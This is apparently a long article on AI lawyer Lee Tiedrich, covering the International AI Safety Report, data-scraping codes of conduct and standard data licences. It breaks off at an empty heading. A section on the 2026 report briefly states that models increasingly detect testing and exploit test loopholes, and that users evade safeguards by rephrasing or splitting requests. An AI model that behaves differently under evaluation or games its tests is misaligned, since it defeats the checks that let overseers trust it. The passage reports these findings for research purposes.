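# Lee Tiedrich on AI law, data rights and international AI safety assessment

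## Tiedrich's career and role in the International AI Safety Report

Lee Tiedrich is an American lawyer and electrical engineer who works on AI law and policy. After almost three decades at the law firm Covington & Burling, she moved to roles at universities, a US government agency and several international bodies, focusing on data, intellectual property and the technical standards that AI rules depend on. She is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bodies like these publish as committees, so someone named in the front matter may have written the text or only commented on a draft.

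### Career and current work

Tiedrich earned a degree in electrical engineering from Duke University in 1988 and a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, according to her Duke faculty profile, *Lee J Tiedrich*. She then spent 28 years at Covington, more than two decades of them as a partner, according to *Lee Tiedrich*, a profile by Analysis Group, an economics consultancy that offers her services as an expert. At Covington, she also helped lead the firm's global AI initiative.

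Tiedrich's appointments after Covington are harder to date because several institutions have left old biographies online. World Policy Conference's *Lee Tiedrich* lists three concurrent Duke appointments, in law, in AI and health, and as an executive in residence. Duke now lists one, as an adjunct professor in its engineering school's graduate programmes. At the University of Maryland, she is the first fellow of the AI institute, a visiting professor and co-director of a technology policy hub, according to the university's *Lee J. Tiedrich*.

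Both universities also still describe her as a senior AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, but that job has ended. Tiedrich told a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, "I spent a year working at NIST" (transcript in Digital Watch's *Welfare for All Ensuring Equitable AI in the Worlds Democracies*, 2026). Her European role seems to be over too. Soon after it opened in 2024, the EU's AI Office chose her for the working group on its code of practice, a voluntary text that helps developers of AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Analysis Group now describes that as past work.

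It is unclear whether Tiedrich still co-chairs the committees on intellectual property and on AI and the environment at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body on responsible AI. Analysis Group describes these roles in the past tense, while *Lee Tiedrich*, a profile by the public affairs consultancy APCO, describes them as current. Both firms wrote after the February 2026 summit, so the timing of the profiles does not resolve the difference.

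Tiedrich also works as a paid adviser. She founded and runs Tiedrich Global Strategies, and both Analysis Group and APCO present her to their clients. Analysis Group describes the work as helping companies, boards and investors profit from AI and data while managing legal and regulatory risk. It includes the "protection and monetization" of data and intellectual property, and support in disputes. Neither firm names her clients, so outsiders cannot compare her policy positions with her clients' interests, and there is no evidence that a client has shaped those positions. Still, her public remarks lean towards voluntary instruments and against early regulation, as do many companies that hire advisers. Her politics point in a different direction, since she served on a policy committee for a Biden campaign. It is sensible to judge her proposals by their arguments and results, and to give no extra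 weight to the posts she has held.

### Hard law, soft law and the bodies that write it

In an interview on 11 February 2026, published in The Regulatory Review as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*, Tiedrich distinguished hard law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, from soft law, meaning standards, guidelines, codes and practical tools. Soft law binds only those who adopt it, unless a statute or contract refers to it. She thinks policymakers need both, and she values soft law mainly for its speed, because a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise an act.

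Tiedrich has worked almost entirely on soft law since Covington. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly richer economies, researches policy and issues common principles. Its best-known contribution in this area is a set of AI principles from 2019. OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann says 50 countries have adopted them, according to a session summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and outside experts together on applied projects, has now joined its work to the OECD's. Analysis Group puts their combined membership at 44 countries. As a consultant to the OECD, Tiedrich co-wrote a 2025 paper on intellectual property and scraped data, which the members approved.

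The partnership's initials, GPAI, are also the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI, the subject of the safety report. General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and generating images. Narrow AI is made for one function; Tiedrich's examples are spam filters and software that screens job applications. The boundary is loose enough that Tiedrich counts AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as general-purpose. So do Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on the ground that researchers can adapt such models to many other problems in biology. The term "systemic risks" could also confuse lawyers, because Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that follow from wide use of AI across society, such as lost jobs, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most powerful models.

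### How the safety report gets made

The report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By Tiedrich's account to The Regulatory Review, the participants accepted that the most advanced AI was developing quickly and that nobody understood its risks well enough, and 30 nations agreed to produce an independent assessment. Britain commissioned the report, and Mila, Bengio's institute, wrote in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

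The comparison with the climate panel holds for the purpose and breaks down on procedure. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. No government approves the text of the AI report. Bengio and colleagues describe a process in which the writers hold the pen from start to finish:

1. A team of more than 30 people, under the chair, two lead writers and the leaders of each chapter, drafts the text. Outside specialists read the early drafts.
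2. The team assembles a single draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The 18 industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
3. The writers consider the comments and act on them "where appropriate". The chair carries ultimate responsibility for the result.

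A secretariat handles the report's operations from Mila and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Britain therefore has a large part in running the project, though Bengio wrote in the first edition that the country had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

A senior adviser reads a near-complete draft and comments on it. The published procedure gives advisers no vote or veto. Being an adviser also does not imply endorsing the text, which, according to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups. The report makes no policy recommendations, so nobody can cite it as Tiedrich's endorsement of a law or standard.

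Tiedrich told The Regulatory Review, "I am a senior adviser", but others have described her role more grandly. The University of Maryland titled its news article on her work "UMD INFO College's Lee Tiedrich Leads Global Efforts to Shape AI Policy", and the moderator of the New Delhi panel introduced the report as something she was "very much an author of". The 2026 edition lists 24 senior advisers, the same number Maryland gives, with Tiedrich under Duke. Most of the others are computer scientists, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and few have a practising lawyer's knowledge. There is no record of which of her comments the writers adopted.

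### The editions, and the American withdrawal

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Tiedrich's interview mistakenly gives the date as July 2024, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives May throughout. Mila announced the first full edition on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris.

The writers finished that edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, which beat earlier systems on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. Because a yearly volume was too slow, the team published two shorter updates later in 2025. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, appeared in October and covered new capabilities and what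 they meant for risk. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026.

| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Countries on the expert panel | 30, including the United States | 29, without the United States |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, broadly | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of capability |
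| Privacy and copyright | A section on each | No section on either |

The United States is the only country that left the report's panel. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on it for the first edition, and the other 29 countries, including China, nominated someone again for the second. American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether the United States objected to the content or to international projects of this kind. Its departure also makes Maryland's description of the report as supported by "more than 30 countries", a common one, slightly wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU in its abstract.

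This probably matters little for the science, because panel members give only technical feedback, American academics still make up much of the writing team, and the large American developers still sent reviewers. But it damages the report's standing as a shared reference in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) records that the United States did endorse the declaration from the New Delhi summit, and takes this as a sign that it may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. If that reading is right, the kind of soft law Tiedrich favours is still possible, though it depends on each administration's position.

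### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The finding most relevant to Tiedrich's work concerns the tests developers run before release to see whether a model can do dangerous things. The value of these tests depends on the model behaving as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between testing and use, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so the tests may miss a dangerous capability. Even without such behaviour, pre-release scores do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

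In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. In one competition an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their attacks, and the International AI Safety Report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

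The International AI Safety Report found that safeguards were improving but that none was good enough alone. Users could still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The report favoured layers of protection, so that one measure might catch what another missed. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve, but most such commitments were voluntary. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, once they are released.

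These findings rest on evidence from before December 2025, and some are now badly out of date. The International AI Safety Report found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, but later systems can complete much longer ones. It also judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, which should not be quoted as an assurance about models released after 2025.

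### Tiedrich at the New Delhi summit

Tiedrich moderated the launch discussion at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The speakers were Bengio, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, the sociologist and fellow senior adviser Alondra Nelson, and Adam Beaumont, who directs the UK AI Security Institute. Digital Watch's summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), reports that she opened with what had changed since 2025 and that Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents. More characteristically, she asked Teo what it takes to turn the science into tools that people with different cultures and norms can use, according to the transcript in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026).

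At the evening panel the same day, she gave her own reading of the report, saying that the field had made progress on evaluations over the past year but "there's still a long way to go". She thought international standards bodies were a good place to fill the gap. She worried about moving "too quickly toward the regulation", before regulators know how to write rules that achieve their aim. She thought it better to agree first on how to test systems, then let each country decide whether to make anything compulsory.

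Only the first half of this is in the report; the second half is Tiedrich's own view. Bengio and colleagues present early action and delay as possible mistakes and do not choose between them, whereas Tiedrich spoke at length about the danger of early action and hardly at all about the danger of delay. She may be right to, but the testing problems in the 2026 edition are also a reason to question her sequence, because a country that waits for reliable evaluations before it considers regulation could wait a long time while the models improve. She struck a similar balance when she spoke to Maryland about the report, saying that it "focuses on risks" "but there are also a lot of benefits to the technology".

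### The fields that dropped out

At the same summit, speakers from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, and from policy groups argued that AI safety has to move beyond purely technical questions, in a session covered by Digital Watch as *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*. They were criticizing the field in general, but the criticism fits the second edition of Bengio's report better than the first, because the second has a narrower scope. A footnote lists four subjects from the 2025 edition that the new one leaves out: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Tiedrich has worked on three of the four.

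The 2025 edition covered two of these, privacy and copyright, at some length. It divided privacy risks into leaks of personal data used to train a model, leaks of data that people supply while using it, and deliberate misuse, such as inferring someone's medical condition from scattered posts. No major AI company had reported a high-profile leak of user data at that point, but Bengio and the other contributors cautioned that such harms can stay hidden for years.

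The copyright section argued that legal uncertainty makes AI safety harder to assess. Courts had not settled whether developers may train models on other people's work without consent, and fear of lawsuits gave developers a reason to conceal their training data. Without access to that data, outside researchers find it harder to judge whether a model is likely to produce biased or private material. Website owners were also blocking the automated programs that collect data, which obstructed archives, academics and others with no interest in training AI. Around 60% of popular datasets in the most widely used open repositories had wrong or missing licence information. Without standard tools, the market relied on custom contracts, which left smaller creators with no clear way to license their work. Tiedrich's own projects address several of these problems, though the report does not credit any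 passage to an individual adviser.

Bengio and colleagues answer the charge of narrowness by saying that they chose to concentrate on the risks where the science is least certain and to leave wider social questions to other assessments, naming the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the division of labour is at least deliberate. The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains, which include human rights, the environment and child safety. Privacy could reasonably come under human rights, but copyright doesn't clearly fit any of the seven. The fullest treatment of copyright in Bengio's series is still the January 2025 report, whose evidence is now two years old.

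## Data scraping, copyright and the proposed voluntary code of conduct

Tiedrich has done most of her copyright work outside the safety report, in the intellectual property project of the Global Partnership on AI. Much of that work concerns data scraping, the automated extraction of data from other people's websites, databases or social media. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on scraped text and images because they could not gather enough by hand. The project's main proposal is a voluntary code of conduct for people who scrape, supply or use this data.

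### How scraped data reaches a model

A developer can run its own crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, or get data from someone else. In *The AI data scraping challenge*, a March 2024 post for the OECD's AI site, Tiedrich names Common Crawl and LAION, which let anyone use their scraped data for free, and Bright Data, which charges for it. The OECD calls such suppliers AI data aggregators. They often pass data on without clear licence terms or a record of where it came from, according to *OECD Report On Data Scraping And AI* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The developer then cleans and stores the data, trains a model on it and releases the model to users, whose prompts may produce output close to the original material.

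| Step | What happens | Rights most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler copies pages from a website | Copyright, database rights, terms of service, privacy |
| Aggregation | A supplier stores, cleans and passes on the copies | Copyright, trade secrets, privacy |
| Training | A developer copies the data again and trains on it | Copyright, licence terms, privacy |
| Output | The model produces text, images or sound for a user | Copyright, trademarks, publicity rights, privacy |

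Copyright is relevant at every step because each can involve making a copy. It protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a chatbot may repeat the news in an article but not necessarily its wording. The EU also gives database makers a separate right that protects their investment in assembling the contents. *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* (Boiko, 2026) examines how both protections apply to scraped databases. Trademark law becomes relevant when a model reproduces a brand, and publicity rights when it imitates someone's face or voice.

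It is not obvious that a bot's owner has agreed to terms of service that no human read. In *Putting GenAI on Notice*, Atkinson (2025) argues that the terms can bind the owner anyway. A bot that copies a whole site also copies the page with the terms, which in Atkinson's view gives whoever deployed it actual notice of the ban on scraping. Atkinson would exempt nonprofits that mainly do scientific research. A court could reasonably reply that having a copy of a page does not mean knowing what is on it. Sheppard Mullin notes that enforceability also varies considerably between countries.

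### From the 2022 guidelines to the OECD paper

The partnership's intellectual property committee first wrote advice for scrapers in 2022, and the OECD's site reposted it in May 2025 as *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data*. One chart lists what to do and what to avoid in any country, and others show which copyright exceptions may apply where. There is no international copyright exception for scraping. American law may permit scraping as fair use, which courts judge by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The EU has exceptions for text and data mining, Japan allows scraping for computerised analysis, and in many other places the law is uncertain. The guidelines carry only the committee's name, so they are weak evidence of Tiedrich's own views.

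In a March 2024 post, Tiedrich describes the benefits of scraped data, such as research on opioid deaths and AI that works in African languages, and then the disputes over consent, payment and imitation. She concludes that no single measure will be enough and proposes a mix of laws, codes of conduct, standard contract terms, technical tools and education. A code could cover which data people may scrape, how they should keep it, and whether they may use it only for initial training or also for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. She also wants codes and contracts to name specific technical tools, so that a rights holder might have a remedy against someone who circumvents one.

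The third text is the OECD's *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* (2025). The University of Maryland calls Tiedrich a co-author and APCO Worldwide calls her the lead author, but the catalogue entry lists only the OECD. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, the OECD names no author either. It credits Tiedrich and Yann Dietrich as co-chairs of the project whose reviews and workshops contributed to the paper, and acknowledges input from Carolyn Blankenship and Tagui Ichikawa. APCO is the only source for "lead author". "Co-author" is more plausible because Tiedrich was a consultant to the OECD, but neither the catalogue entry nor the announcement confirms it.

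The paper's contents are a better guide to her influence than the job titles. Four of the five measures in her 2024 post reappear as the paper's four main tools. The fifth is new laws, which the OECD treats as an option some countries may want in the longer term.

The OECD's working party on AI governance discussed data scraping in November 2023 and June 2024, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, and the Global Partnership on AI approved and released the paper on 30 January 2025. The OECD's catalogue dates it 9 February. Analysis Group says that all the member countries "adopted" the policy Tiedrich co-wrote, but this overstates its weight, because the members approved a paper offering "preliminary considerations and potential policy approaches". Approving it did not oblige any country to regulate scraping, and there was no code for companies to sign.

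### What the code would contain

The OECD meant the four tools to work together. Technical tools would let rights holders control access to their data, monitor contracts automatically and receive payment directly. Standard contract terms would give the parties a starting point for a licence. Awareness campaigns would teach creators how to protect their work and teach users which prompts are likely to infringe someone's rights. The code of conduct could bring these measures together by including the standard terms and committing its members to using the technical tools.

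The proposed code would start with shared definitions, which are harder to settle than they look. Abreu Advogados' *OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence, Data Scraping and the Challenges* (2025), a summary by a Portuguese law firm, quotes the OECD paper's working definition as "the automatic extraction of AI training data" from the web and other sources. Norton Rose Fulbright gives a broader definition that doesn't mention training and covers any information that software automatically pulls from sites, databases or social media run by someone else. The difference matters because some AI search services copy articles to answer users' questions without training on them, and a code built on the narrower definition might not cover them at all.

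A participant in an Open Source Initiative forum pointed out in *Paper on "data scraping" by OECD* that neither version matches the EU's legal term, "text and data mining". EU law defines that as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends, while scraping is the collection that comes before the analysis. A company could therefore sign a code about scraping and still not know whether the EU's mining exception covers what it then does with the data.

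The code would give aggregators and users of data separate duties. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because an aggregator knows where the data came from and a developer controls what the model does with it. For developers, Norton Rose Fulbright lists possible duties on how they acquire data, what technical safeguards they install and what they require of their own users. The code could also recommend how to document data and set up a registry to monitor who follows the code. The OECD's announcement mentions the registry only briefly and does not name an auditor for the entries or a penalty for false ones.

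### An invented case

Suppose a regional newspaper has put forty years of articles online. Its terms of service forbid AI training, but nobody has updated its robots.txt file, where site owners list the pages crawlers should avoid. An aggregator copies 400,000 articles, removes the bylines and copyright notices, and sells the collection to a developer abroad. A year later, the developer's chatbot reproduces long passages from the paper's investigations. It also credits the paper with a story it never ran, and tells a user about the old conviction of a local man who has never been a public figure.

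Without a code, the newspaper may never find out how its articles got into the model. If it does, it can sue the developer over the copied passages and perhaps over the misuse of its name. If it also discovers the aggregator, it can sue that company for breaking the terms of service. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, notes that companies that facilitate scraping could be liable for later infringements, so the aggregator might also be liable for what its customer did.

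If the aggregator and the developer had both joined a well-drafted code, the aggregator would have recorded each article's source and terms and passed this record to the developer. The developer would have seen the ban on training and could have dropped the articles or asked for a licence. The newspaper could have found both companies in the registry and known whom to contact. Filters on the chatbot's output might have caught the long copied passages.

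The code could not settle whether the training was lawful. If a court in the developer's country called it fair use, the developer would be paying for what its competitors took for free, and might leave the code. An aggregator outside the code could keep selling the same articles for less. The local man would gain very little, because the newspaper can license its own articles but cannot consent on his behalf.

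The open robots.txt file is the most realistic detail in the example. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the OECD found that many websites fail to configure the file to match their own terms of service. Even a correctly configured file works only if the crawler obeys it. In a large 2025 study, cited in *ScrapeBench* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that scrapers obey such files selectively. *ScrapeBench* tests whether AI agents comply with the law when they scrape websites. A voluntary code could commit its signatories to obeying these files, but it would not bind anyone else.

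### Lawsuits as the alternative

Tiedrich accepts that lawsuits may eventually reach the right result. She objects to relying on them alone because they are expensive and slow, they leave everyone uncertain in the meantime, and many people with a grievance cannot afford to sue.

She has been right about the delay. The New York Times had already sued OpenAI and Microsoft when she wrote in March 2024, and the federal court in New York was still issuing rulings in the copyright litigation against OpenAI on 15 December 2025. Older scraping disputes also took years. A Californian court was still ruling in 2022 in the dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ.

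The early fair use decisions also leave much uncertain. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a federal judge in California held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, but suggested that other authors could win with a better case. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. A lawyer can reconcile these decisions, since they depend on how the company got its copies, what evidence the parties brought and whether the product competed with the original, but a small publisher could not tell from them whether it would win.

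Class actions reduce the disadvantage of unequal means that Tiedrich describes, because they let many people share one lawsuit. Anthropic's settlement of a class action brought by writers offered payment to some who could never have sued alone. However, class actions leave out anyone whose work falls outside the court's definition of the class, and they need lawyers who expect to be paid at the end.

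Lawsuits have also produced licences, the result Tiedrich wants from contracts. Warner Music Group settled with two AI music companies, Udio and Suno, within a week of each other in November 2025, and the Suno settlement provides for licensed AI music. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that some major rights holders went to court because they were unwilling or unable to reach voluntary agreements with AI companies. The New York Times sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025, alleging that it had scraped articles and reproduced them word for word despite repeated demands to stop. A voluntary code would probably have added little to those demands if Perplexity had declined to join.

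Litigation and voluntary agreement are less like alternatives than Tiedrich's argument suggests, because a developer has more reason to buy a licence when a court might otherwise make it pay damages. She argues only against relying on lawsuits alone, which leaves room for this, but her post treats them mainly as a burden. Enforcement can also achieve things a code cannot. Tiedrich notes that the Federal Trade Commission had already made companies give up AI models they trained on data without proper consent.

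### Whether a voluntary code can work

Sheppard Mullin objects that voluntary commitments are easy to adopt but work only if everyone adopts them, and that "bad actors are unlikely to comply". The British government convened a working group to write a code of conduct on copyright and AI, hoping to increase the number of licences for data mining, but the group failed to reach agreement. Tiedrich reports this failure in one sentence of her post and still goes on to recommend codes of conduct.

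A different code might still succeed where the British one failed, because the British group was attempting something especially difficult. A code meant to increase licensing has to address who needs permission and, eventually, who pays. Rights holders and developers disagree about both, and neither side has much reason to compromise while it thinks it might win in court or in parliament. Much of the OECD's proposal is more modest. An aggregator can record where its data came from without conceding that it needed a licence, although it may hesitate to create evidence that a claimant could use against it.

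The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a more encouraging case. Developers who sign it promise not to circumvent technical barriers to scraping, to avoid listed piracy sites and to describe how their crawlers work. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to respect EU copyright law even if they do not sign. Signing gives them a way to meet that duty, and the British working group had nothing comparable to offer.

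Even so, the EU's code has had problems. Meta declined to sign it. In December 2025, the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) noted that the European Commission had still not published the list of piracy sites that developers had promised to avoid. The Commission was also still working out how website owners should object to data mining. It held a consultation on the technical protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to the references in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how to measure opt-outs from AI training. The OECD wants a code and standard tools to settle practical details like these, which were still missing months after the EU's code was published.

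The European example is much stronger evidence for a code based on a legal duty than for a standalone one. The EU's code addresses model developers but not the aggregators who supply them, a gap the OECD's version could fill. Nearly two years after the OECD paper, however, no international scraping code of the kind it describes appears to be in force. A related paper, *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Tiedrich's former co-chair but not by Tiedrich, draws on 25 interviews and two workshops to study how data holders and developers could share data by agreement.

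### Privacy

Privacy law applies to personal data on a website even if the site's owner has granted a licence. Tiedrich's post cites a joint statement on scraping by twelve data protection authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia. According to a summary on Mondaq, they emphasised that privacy law in most countries covers personal data that anyone can see online, and that mass scraping can count as a data breach that companies must report. All twelve later endorsed a concluding statement, as did the authorities of Guernsey, Monaco, Spain and Israel, as *GPA's Working Group Published Its Concluding Joint Statement on Data Scraping* records. They also encouraged companies to use AI to protect personal data from unlawful scraping.

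The OECD's profile of Tiedrich lists her as a member of its Expert Group on AI, Data, and Privacy, which was set up to bring together specialists in AI and privacy. Her membership doesn't make her an author of the OECD's publications on the subject. Winston Maxwell, Clarisse Girot and Karine Perset signed the OECD's June 2024 post on AI and privacy. *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, which the OECD's digital policy committee approved in July 2025, names no individual author. The paper is useful background to the scraping debate because it covers scraping alongside other sources of training data, such as commercial licences, open datasets and voluntary donations.

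European regulators have since gone further than the joint statements or the OECD. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI. They cover private companies that scrape personal data themselves, hire a contractor to do it or buy a dataset, according to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

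Under the draft, a developer would most likely have to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to use personal data without consent if its need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the draft as effectively ruling out consent as a basis. A scraper has no practical way to ask millions of people for permission. If the final version keeps these terms, a developer that falls under EU privacy law could not excuse itself by saying that an aggregator did the scraping. It would have to examine the data it buys, one of the practices the OECD hoped to encourage through a voluntary code.

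## Standard contracts for sharing data and AI models

Some organisations are willing to let a developer train on their data but never do, because the two sides can't agree on a contract. In 2021, Tiedrich's committee at the Global Partnership on AI began studying whether standard contract terms could help. These are ready-made clauses, or whole licences, that parties can adopt instead of writing their own.

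### Why willing holders keep their data

The project's first report, *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, came out in November 2022. Tiedrich wrote it with Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, and Daria Kim, who worked under Drexl. The report begins with the difficulty of setting a price. A dataset's value depends on what someone learns from it, which neither side knows during the negotiation. The holder asks for a lot because it worries about giving away a competitive advantage, and the buyer, who still has to pay for the analysis, finds the price too high.

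The law adds to the uncertainty, because the overlapping rights and national differences that complicate scraping also affect voluntary deals. People further up the supply chain may have rights that neither party knows about. Most people interviewed for the report also said that disputes over liability hinder deals.

Company surveys also cited in the report make liability look less important. In a 2017 European Commission consultation, only 5% of respondents gave fear of liability as a reason for not using other companies' data. In another study, 15% of companies called liability costs an obstacle to sharing. The Commission later surveyed 979 small and medium-sized firms. About a third had tried to get data from another company, and 39% of those, or roughly one in eight of all firms surveyed, had difficulties. Most of the firms that had difficulties complained of unfair practices such as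 very high fees, which a standard form would not lower. These surveys predate the boom in generative AI, so demand for data is probably higher now, but they suggest that contracts are only part of the problem.

### Why Creative Commons does not fit

Tiedrich cites the success of Creative Commons licences for text and images, and of open-source licences for software, as a model for standard contracts for data and AI models. The Creative Commons licence CC BY lets anyone reuse a work if they give credit. CC BY-NC also forbids commercial use. Nobody has to negotiate, and users soon learn to recognise the terms.

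These licences rest on copyright, and many datasets consist of facts that copyright does not protect. Where a user needs no permission, the licence has little basis for imposing conditions. Creative Commons acknowledged in 2021 that it was not always clear whether its licences applied to AI training. Open licences also use the copyright concept of a "derivative work" to set terms for things people build from the original. That concept may not settle which terms apply to a model trained on facts such as temperature readings.

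The older standard terms still work for data that holders want to share with everyone. Creative Commons' *Licensing Best Practices for the Sharing of Scientific Data* (2026) recommends standard legal terms and metadata to anyone publishing open data. The gap Tiedrich wants to fill mostly concerns data that holders will share only under certain conditions.

Other organisations had already tried to standardise data-sharing contracts. Microsoft wrote a form agreement for sharing data solely to train AI models. It requires the recipient to release the resulting model as open source. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published a data licence that users, especially non-lawyers, found too complex. Its shorter replacement dropped the terms on privacy and confidentiality. Tiedrich and colleagues knew of no data licence that had been adopted as widely as Creative Commons.

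### Three studies of demand

For the 2022 report, the committee reviewed the literature and interviewed people from eight organisations, including Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Creative Commons. All agreed that some standard approaches would make sharing much easier. But the committee had chosen them for their experience with standard contracts or data deals, and several of the organisations had published their own templates. Creative Commons' general counsel, one of the interviewees, also advised the project. Tiedrich and colleagues warn against generalising from the interviews. The interviews are better evidence of how negotiations fail than of how many companies would use a standard form. Tiedrich and colleagues recommended that a broad range of interested parties draft the terms, but did not draft any themselves.

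The committee held two workshops in 2023, one at the Max Planck Institute in Munich and one at Duke's premises in Washington. They led to *Fostering Contractual Pathways for Responsible AI Data and Model Sharing*, a 2023 report that the OECD reposted in 2025. *Contracts for Sharing Data and Models for the Development of AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, is by Drexl, Alban Avdulla, Kim and Tiedrich. Tiedrich and Avdulla wrote in their summary, *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing*, that demand was still strong, that efforts to meet it were at an early stage, and that many participants wanted common definitions. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it, so readers cannot tell whether small data holders wanted the same things as large developers.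 People who attend a workshop on standard contracts are also likely to think them useful.

The third study, *Unlocking Data Collaboration*, came from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and Duke's engineering school. The researchers conducted 15 interviews and an online survey across eight jurisdictions. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, paid for the work with an unrestricted grant. In *Data Collaboration Survey from Duke and ODI*, Kanter (2024) asked the consortium's members to take part and told them the study would inform the development of standard licence terms. The Linux Foundation's *AI Data Sharing Survey* (2024) also invited open-source developers. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers may not represent data holders in general. MLCommons' summary does not give the number of responses.

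The study is more useful on the problems with existing licences. Universities and non-profits often could not tell whether an activity counted as "non-commercial", according to *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?*, a January 2025 post co-written by Thomas Carey-Wilson of the Open Data Institute about the research. MLCommons adds that commonly used licences do not make clear who has rights in a model trained on the data, or in its output.

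### What a licence has to settle

Tiedrich and colleagues suggest starting with separate definitions for the original data, whatever the recipient makes from it, the untrained model and the trained model. The parties could then decide who owns each item and who may use it for what, whereas a licence that only mentions "the data" leaves most of this to a court.

Personal data needs its own clauses. Microsoft's forms forbid users from trying to identify people in anonymised data, and have attachments where the parties can name the privacy laws that apply. Some holders never hand the data over and use federated learning instead, in which the developer trains the model on the holder's own computers and takes away only the results. This gives the holder much more control than a promise does, but it requires a lot of computing power, and the contract has to describe the arrangement.

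Suppliers usually disclaim as much liability as they can. The Montreal Data License, for example, provides data "as is". This is simple, but it leaves the developer with the risk of errors and of claims by third parties. It also doesn't help the developer meet regulatory duties, such as the requirement for high-quality training data in high-risk systems in the draft of the EU's AI Act that was current in 2022. Principles published by the American and European Law Institutes include a compromise in which suppliers must choose recipients carefully and impose safeguards, and are liable only if they fail to do so. The parties would still have to agree on what good data is, which depends on the purpose.

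Attribution is awkward because a model may learn from millions of items without reproducing any of them. MLCommons suggests that software could give credit automatically. Tracing an output back to its sources is much harder, and Constantin and colleagues found the available methods unworkable at scale. One requires retraining the model repeatedly with different items left out. A more modest clause could require developers to name the dataset in the model's documentation.

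### An invented example: the speech recordings

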